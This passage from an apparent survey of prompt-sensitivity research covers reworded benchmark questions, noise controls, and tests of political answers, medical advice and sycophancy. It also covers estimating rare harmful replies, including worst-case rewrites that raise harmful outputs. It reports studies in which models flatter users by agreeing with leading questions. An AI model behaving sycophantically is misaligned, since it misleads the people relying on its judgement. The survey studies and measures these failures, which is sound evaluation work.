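The study covers TruthfulQA, SimpleQA, GSM8K, MATH-500, MMLU and BFCL, which tests whether a model calls the right software tool with the right inputs. It ran 18 to 21 models on each benchmark, from Qwen-3 0.6B to GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-Mini. It included none of the current leading models, and its main comparison left out reasoning modes.

GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rewordings from cues such as "reorder the clauses" or "casual". The researchers dropped any that shared more than 80% of their words with the original, then applied the automatic checks of meaning described earlier. They kept questions with at least five usable wordings, which left 106 to 902 questions per benchmark, with a median of 7 to 10 wordings per question. They also dropped a wording if even one model's answer to it couldn't be scored, so unreadable answers don't count as errors here,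 though they apparently did in Brittlebench.

Annotators examined 1,072 pairs of wordings from SimpleQA, TruthfulQA and GSM8K, and agreed with the automatic checks on 97% to 98% of them. No annotators checked the other three benchmarks. Even this small error rate matters, because one faulty rewording can make a reliable question look sensitive to phrasing. If 2.3% of GSM8K's rewordings were faulty and a typical question had six, about 13% of the questions would have at least one faulty rewording. The same calculation gives about 15% for TruthfulQA.

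This table shows medians across models, in percent. The last column is the share of questions where the benchmark's own wording got a different verdict from most wordings.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Reliable | Brittle | Original against the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 49.3 | 18.5 | 55.0 | 15.3 |
| MMLU | 70.6 | 46.1 | 37.0 | 11.3 |
| MATH-500 | 84.0 | 68.9 | 23.6 | 4.7 |
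| BFCL | 74.2 | 58.2 | 23.5 | 4.9 |
| GSM8K | 93.8 | 77.8 | 19.7 | 3.4 |
| SimpleQA | 2.9 | 0.5 | 6.0 | 2.1 |

Faulty rewordings could explain much of the brittle share on GSM8K, but not the 55% brittle share on TruthfulQA. SimpleQA's brittle share is low only because most models could answer almost none of its questions.

Guessing also raises Access@5 on MMLU, since a model that picks at random among four options has a 76% chance of at least one right answer in five tries. It is therefore risky to treat success on one wording as a sign that the model knows the answer. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) makes that inference in a different setting. It rewords the answer options and gives each the score of its best wording, on the grounds that a model that favours an option in any reasonable form knows the fact. It does the same for the wrong options, which offers some protection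 against rewarding luck.

### Which of two similar models is better

Among 118 pairs of models whose mean accessibility differed by at most 2 points, Access@5 and Reliable@5 ranked the two models in opposite orders in 62 pairs, or 53%. Part of this disagreement follows from the arithmetic. Access@2 and Reliable@2 always add up to twice the mean, so if two models have exactly equal means, a model that is ahead on one measure must be behind on the other. The measures for five wordings behave similarly.

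The size of the reversals is therefore more informative. In 11 of the pairs, the gaps on Reliable@5 and Access@5 both exceeded 2 points, and in 8 of those both gaps were statistically significant. The largest reversal was between two versions of the same model on MMLU. Llama-3 8B was 10.0 points ahead of Llama-3.1 8B on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points behind on Access@5. On BFCL, GPT-5.4-Mini led Qwen-3 1.7B by 9.6 points on Reliable@5 and trailed it by 6.8 on Access@5.

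One wording per question was enough to rank the models roughly. Kendall's tau between the rankings by accuracy and by mean accessibility was 0.90 to 0.99, consistent with the stable rankings that Lunardi and colleagues found. But among 164 pairs of models with accuracies within 3 points of each other, the more accurate model had fewer reliable questions in 40 pairs, and the difference was significant in 16 of those.

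An earlier paper by the same team, *Same Question, Different Answers*, shows how averages can hide these differences. Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA both with the original wordings and by majority vote over all wordings, yet the verdict differed on 23% of the questions. (Some of these changes were between a wrong answer and no answer, which the paper marks separately.)

An evaluator can measure accessibility without running more prompts than an ordinary evaluation by testing two wordings on half the questions. In simulations with the study's data, this design estimated mean accessibility about as precisely as accuracy on five of the six benchmarks, but less precisely on MATH-500, which has the fewest questions. Access@2 and Reliable@2 were harder to estimate on TruthfulQA, where the estimates were reliably within 5 points for only about half the models. Unlike PromptEval, which estimates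 quantiles over templates, this design keeps the results for each question together.

### Wording against chance

A model may give different answers to the same prompt, so disagreement between two wordings doesn't prove that the wording mattered. To separate the effect of wording from this random variation, Faghih and colleagues ran four models on about 400 questions from three benchmarks. Each question had seven wordings, and each model answered every wording five times at temperature 0.7, which makes its output partly random.

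In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, rewording a question changed whether the answer was correct more often than repeating the question in the same words did. The exception was Llama-3.1 8B on SimpleQA, where it answered only about 1% of questions correctly. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, one answer was correct and the other incorrect in 6.6% of pairs with the same wording and 17.2% of pairs with different wordings.

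The gap between those figures has a simple interpretation. Let $p_f$ be the chance of a right answer with wording $f$, and $\bar p$ its average over the wordings of a question. Two answers to the same wording disagree with probability $2p_f(1-p_f)$, and two answers to independently chosen wordings with probability $2\bar p(1-\bar p)$. Averaging over wordings and subtracting gives

$$2\bar p(1-\bar p) - \mathbb{E}_f\big[2p_f(1-p_f)\big] = 2\,\mathrm{Var}_f(p_f)$$

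The gap would be zero if every wording had the same chance of success. For Qwen-3 8B it is 10.6 points, so about 60% of the variation within a question came from the wording and 40% from chance. The marking procedure was the same for the repeated answers, so random marking errors count as chance here.

A study that had run each wording once would have attributed the whole 17.2% to wording. Much of the earlier research has this problem. Brittlebench's variance decomposition, for example, counts differences between runs as prompt effects. The problem is greatest for claims about individual questions, for small tests, and for extremes such as the worst score or the spread. Averages over thousands of questions are less affected because random changes mostly cancel. The control also used only four models and reworded questions instead of templates, so researchers can't use the 60% to correct older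 results.

Setting the temperature to zero, as the main experiments did, reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. When the researchers reran all the GSM8K wordings with three models, one of them both with and without its reasoning mode, only 1.2% to 2.3% of the verdicts on rewordings changed. But each question has several wordings, so the estimated accessibility of 5.5% to 11.6% of the questions changed. Noise could therefore account for a substantial part of another of the study's results, that switching on Qwen3's reasoning mode changed the accessibility of 27% of GSM8K questions.

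On MMLU, Qwen3's accuracy fell by an average of 3.0 points with reasoning across six model sizes, while the share of reliable questions fell by 10.9 points. The reliable share fell for all six sizes, including the 8-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy rose by 6.2 points. On GSM8K, the reliable share rose more than accuracy did with reasoning.

Other studies use similar controls. *JudgeSense* gives each judge model the same item four times, twice under each of two wordings, and subtracts the judge's agreement between repeats of the same wording from its agreement across wordings. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, most of all when judges rated a summary from 1 to 5. A judge that is very inconsistent even when the wording stays the same can appear insensitive to rewording, because its agreement is already low. The benchmark therefore doesn't interpret results where a judge's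 repeated answers to the same wording agree less than 90% of the time. *Compared to What?* (2026) treats repeated sampling as the minimum standard for studies that change one detail of a prompt, such as its tone. Its stricter standard is that the change should have a larger effect than an ordinary paraphrase.

### Whose wordings

Repeated sampling doesn't help with the other unknown, $D_q$. The estimates give every wording equal weight, as plain averages over templates do, which can cause large errors. If a model fails on one wording in ten, its estimated accessibility is 0.9. If half of all users choose that wording, the true figure is 0.5, and if almost nobody does, it is close to 1. Faghih and colleagues suggest weighting wordings by how often people use them, which would require records of real requests.

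The logged user queries that researchers have examined look quite unlike machine paraphrases. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) analysed 1,000 queries from the logs of a Danish question-answering system. Only 21% were well-formed sentences, and about 9% were single words. The queries averaged 7 words, compared with 14 for questions that GPT-3.5 had rewritten to sound natural. A filter that requires the original question and its rewording to imply each other would probably reject most such fragments.

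Asking a model to write like a user doesn't solve this. In *AutoSim* (2026), a model playing a search user wrote 37.5 words per message, against 12.8 for real users. The researchers tried a terse instruction, repeated revision of the prompt, and examples of real messages. Some of these changed the summary statistics, but a classifier could still easily tell the simulated sessions from real ones. The difference can also affect scores. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that customer-service agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, who were wordier, more polite and more forthcoming. *Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025) controls the paraphrasing more closely, with rules based on how users write and a check that each result is realistic.

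Some questions can't be reworded. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, ran up to ten rewordings per question on 17 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but had no acceptable rewording for 14 of its 236 questions. For two others, the model writing the rewordings failed repeatedly, so the researchers swapped names joined by "and" instead.

It isn't clear whether machine paraphrases make models look more or less consistent than they are for real users. *Same Question, Different Answers* argues that clean paraphrases give a lower bound on disagreement between answers, since real requests are messier. But if most people choose among a few common wordings, they may see less disagreement than a varied set of equally weighted paraphrases suggests. Access@k and Reliable@k assume that each attempt uses an independently chosen wording. Someone who gets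 a bad answer usually rewords the question in response to it, and one person's wordings tend to resemble each other, so five real attempts could succeed more or less often than the formulas predict.

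## Alignment and medical tests repeated with other wordings, 2026

Most of the tests described so far have correct answers. Other tests measure how a model behaves, such as which political views it expresses or whether it flatters users. If a question has no correct answer and two wordings get opposite replies, an evaluator can't call either reply a mistake. In tests of medical advice or dangerous information, a rare bad reply can matter more than the average score.

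### A political questionnaire with ten opening questions

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. It examines the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements, such as "The rich are too highly taxed", each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The answers place a person on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian.

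When Röttger and colleagues didn't insist on a choice, four of the ten models never gave a valid answer, and the most compliant one gave valid answers for 76% of the statements. Most earlier studies had therefore demanded a choice. Röttger and colleagues did the same, adding "or I will lose my job" to the demand, and then reworded only the opening question. They tested ten versions on Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5, the two models that answered most often. The table shows the versions that changed each model's scores the most. Negative numbers mean left and libertarian.

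| Model | Opening question | Economic | Social |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | "What is your perspective on" | −3.6 | −5.2 |
| Mistral-7B | "How do you perceive" | −6.0 | −3.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | "How do you perceive" | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | "State your opinion on" | −3.2 | −4.4 |

Each model moved about 3 points on scales that run from −10 to 10. That is more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's 2020 chart, though the chart evidently puts them quite close together. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter. Their answers to individual statements were less consistent. Across the ten versions, Mistral switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 14 of the 62 statements, and GPT-3.5 on 23.

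The answers changed again when the researchers asked for a blog post or a reply to a reporter instead of a multiple-choice answer. Mistral mostly agreed with 23 statements in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and GPT-3.5 did the same with 19. Neither model switched in the other direction. All ten multiple-choice templates required the model to pick an option, so averaging over them couldn't have revealed the effect of that requirement. Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models in the situations where people use them, and limiting any claim about a model's opinions to the situation tested.

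### Leading questions in 106 models

Those models date from 2023, but newer ones are also sensitive to wording when asked for opinions. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users because they seem to want agreement. The study asked 106 models, including recent ones such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. Each prompt allowed only "yes" or "no". Parikh asked about both options of each decision, so a model that consistently preferred one option would agree half the time.

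The table shows how often the models agreed, in percent. The last two columns are for questions reworded as statements ending in "right?" or "maybe?".

| Neutral question | Neutral | "…, right?" | "…, maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48 | 41 | 68 |
| The same, after naming both options | 31 | 29 | 59 |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71 | 54 | 75 |

A common way to measure sycophancy is to subtract the agreement rate with a neutral question from the rate with a leading one. For leading questions that add "right?", the difference is −7, −1 or −17 points, depending on which of three neutral wordings is used. With the first wording, 35 models agreed significantly less when the user added "right?" and 8 agreed more. With the second, 14 agreed less and 12 more, and with the third, 81 agreed less and none more. The choice of neutral question can therefore make the same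 models look balanced or strongly resistant to leading questions.

The choice of wording also affects whether models appear to have improved over time. With the first wording, newer models tended to resist "right?" more than older ones from the same family, but with the third, release order didn't predict resistance.

Comparing "maybe?" with "right?" avoids the neutral question. The "maybe?" wording drew 21 to 30 points more agreement on average, and nearly every model showed a difference in the same direction. Part of this difference may be reasonable, since "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" can mean that Luna *might* be better, which could be true of both names.

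Averaging over framings would hide these effects. With the first wording, Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less than in the neutral condition when the user added "right?" and 14 points more when the user added "maybe?", but the average is a drop of only 9 points.

### When a new framing is a new test

Changing a colon or replacing "view" with "opinion" shouldn't change what a question means. Changes in tone and framing are harder to classify this way because they can carry information. Someone who writes "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" has given a fairly good reason to choose Luna. That wording raised agreement by 24 points on average in Parikh's study, and it isn't obvious that the models were wrong to agree.

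Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, propose that a model may adapt its tone to the user but should keep the same judgement if the facts haven't changed. They gave nine open models the same situations in eight versions. One was neutral, six added a cue such as confidence, distress or a plea for reassurance, and one asked for an independent judgement. Their sensitivity score is the share of pairs of versions in which one reply is sycophantic and the other isn't. If $s$ of the eight replies are sycophantic, the score for that situation is

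$$\frac{s(8-s)}{28}$$

If one reply out of eight differs from the rest, the score is 7/28, or 0.25, and an even split gives the maximum of 0.57. The score doesn't show which way a reply changed. A model that flatters the user in seven versions but stops when asked for an independent judgement gets 0.25, although it did what the user asked.

The separate effects of the cues are therefore more useful. A plea for reassurance made models 22 points more likely to agree with statements based on unsupported assumptions and 15 points more likely to side with people a Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong.

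On a subset of the data, Huang and colleagues then reworded the plea in two ways and found average effects of 20 and 14 points. The request for reassurance evidently mattered more than the exact phrase. A good design for tests of conduct is to write several paraphrases of each framing, average over them, and report the framings separately.

Factual questions offer a clearer standard because the user's opinion shouldn't affect the answer. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 14 open models on about 42,000 such questions, with 21 ways of adding a user's opinion. When the opinion was wrong, "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" lowered accuracy the most, by 29 points to 28%. The next most damaging version attributed the wrong answer to an expert and lowered accuracy by 16 points.

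But X is a literally correct answer to "What do we think the answer is?", so the framing with the largest effect arguably changed the question. Varying whether the user claimed expertise or put pressure on the model changed accuracy by at most 2 points in each case.

### Asking doctors whether the case is still the same

In medicine, an evaluator can ask experts whether a rewording matters. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to rewrite patient cases in four ways: swapping or removing the patient's gender, and making the tone more emphatic or more uncertain. Ten physicians and five models then answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, should see a clinician, and needed a test or referral. The majority answer of three physicians on the original case was treated as correct.

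A rewrite might accidentally change a case's medical content. In one example, arms that "sometimes hurt" became arms that "really sometimes hurt", which could suggest worse pain. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only the cases where the physicians' majority verdict stayed the same after the rewrite. The table shows the average change in accuracy on those cases, in percentage points.

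| | Manage at home | See a clinician | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| GPT-4o | −2.2 | −6.0 | −2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −0.7 | −12.5 | −19.5 |
| MedGemma-27B | −3.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −4.6 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −6.9 | −16.3 | −15.6 |

(DeepSeek's −0.7 is probably a misprint for −10.7, which would match the overall change of −14.2 that the paper reports.)

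The physicians' row is close to zero largely because of how the researchers selected the cases, so it isn't fair evidence that doctors are more consistent than models. The drops for DeepSeek and Qwen are still too large to dismiss. Gourabathina and colleagues concede that an unchanged yes-or-no answer doesn't prove that two descriptions are clinically equivalent, but checking for one is much better than asking a language model whether a paraphrase keeps the meaning.

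They also found that most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and that rewriting often made this worse. Accuracy treats advising a needless clinic visit the same as advising someone with a serious illness to stay at home, so a report on medical advice should count the two errors separately.

### Repeating the same medical question

In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of clinical trials and asked questions in positive and negative forms, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?". A judge model recorded whether each reply concluded that the treatment raised an outcome, lowered it, left it unchanged or had an uncertain effect.

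Replies to opposite framings reached the same conclusion 72.0% of the time. In the control, where the models answered the same positive question twice, the two replies agreed 76.2% of the time. Most of the disagreement therefore occurred without any change of wording, and the framing added about 4 points. When the user kept pressing the same view over four turns, the difference grew to about 8 points.

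Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, reports larger dangers from rewording, but on weaker evidence. The study tested five older models (GPT-3.5, Llama 3, BioLlama3, ClinicalBERT and BioBERT) on questions from MedMCQA, a medical exam dataset. Software replaced medical terms with supposed synonyms or changed the sentence structure. The study mainly measured how similar each reply was to a reference answer, what share of replies were valid, and what share of the valid replies followed the format instructions.

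For GPT-3.5, one of the similarity scores fell from 92.1 to 89.1 with new terms and to 87.2 with new sentence structures. The share of valid replies fell from 99.2% to 96.1% and 94.2%, respectively. The paper's conclusion says accuracy fell from 98–99% to 94–95%, but its results table has no accuracy figures, and those numbers resemble the shares of valid replies.

Similarity is also a poor measure of safety. "Give the drug" and "Do not give the drug" share most of their words, and Alkaeed acknowledges that such measures can miss a negation. Some of the rewordings are also doubtful, such as one that replaces "auscultation", which means listening to the body, with "stethoscope". The study supports the conclusion that rewording made these models' replies somewhat less similar to the reference answers, but it doesn't establish how often rewording led to dangerous advice.

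### Why a few templates miss rare failures

Suppose a model gives harmful advice under 1 of 20 equally common templates and safe advice under the other 19. Its average rate of harmful advice is 5%. An evaluator who draws five of the 20 templates at random will miss the bad one with probability

$$\frac{\binom{19}{5}}{\binom{20}{5}} = \frac{15}{20} = 75\%$$

Three-quarters of such evaluators would report a rate of 0%, and the rest would report 20%. Their estimates would be right on average, but none of them would report the correct rate.

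Running the same five templates more often doesn't raise the chance of catching this model. A second model that gives harmful advice at random 5% of the time under every template would have the same average. With 20 runs of each of five templates, an evaluator has a 99.4% chance of catching the second model at least once, but still only a 25% chance of catching the first.

Passing a test with five templates is also weak evidence that a model is safe. If an evaluator draws five templates at random from a very large pool and the model passes with all of them, it could still fail with up to 45% of the pool, at the 95% confidence level. If the model fails with 5% of the pool, the evaluator needs to draw 59 templates to have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

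For serious harms, evaluators should report how many templates they tried, how many produced any failure, and the failure rate under the worst one. They can also search for bad wordings instead of drawing them at random. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that 11% of harmful requests drew at least one harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B in 100 tries with the original wording, compared with 61% with the worst rewrite. People should read the flagged replies, because the judge that flags them can also be wrong. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful replies ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on how the judge's instructions were worded.

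Some failures are too rare for any affordable test to catch directly. If each request has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful reply, a test of 1,000 requests has about a 1% chance of finding one, but a million users' requests will almost certainly produce several. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate such risks by extrapolation:

1. For each test request, they estimate the probability $p$ of a harmful reply, which can be tiny even if every reply they have seen was safe.
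2. They convert it to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$.
3. They plot the logarithm of the share of requests above each score. Among the riskiest requests, the points lie roughly on a straight line.
4. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate the riskiest request in a much larger set.

When 900 requests were used to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value. But the method assumes that the test requests come from the same distribution as the real ones. If users phrase requests in ways that the test set leaves out, the forecast can be far too low. Five templates written by one research group are unlikely to cover all those phrasings.
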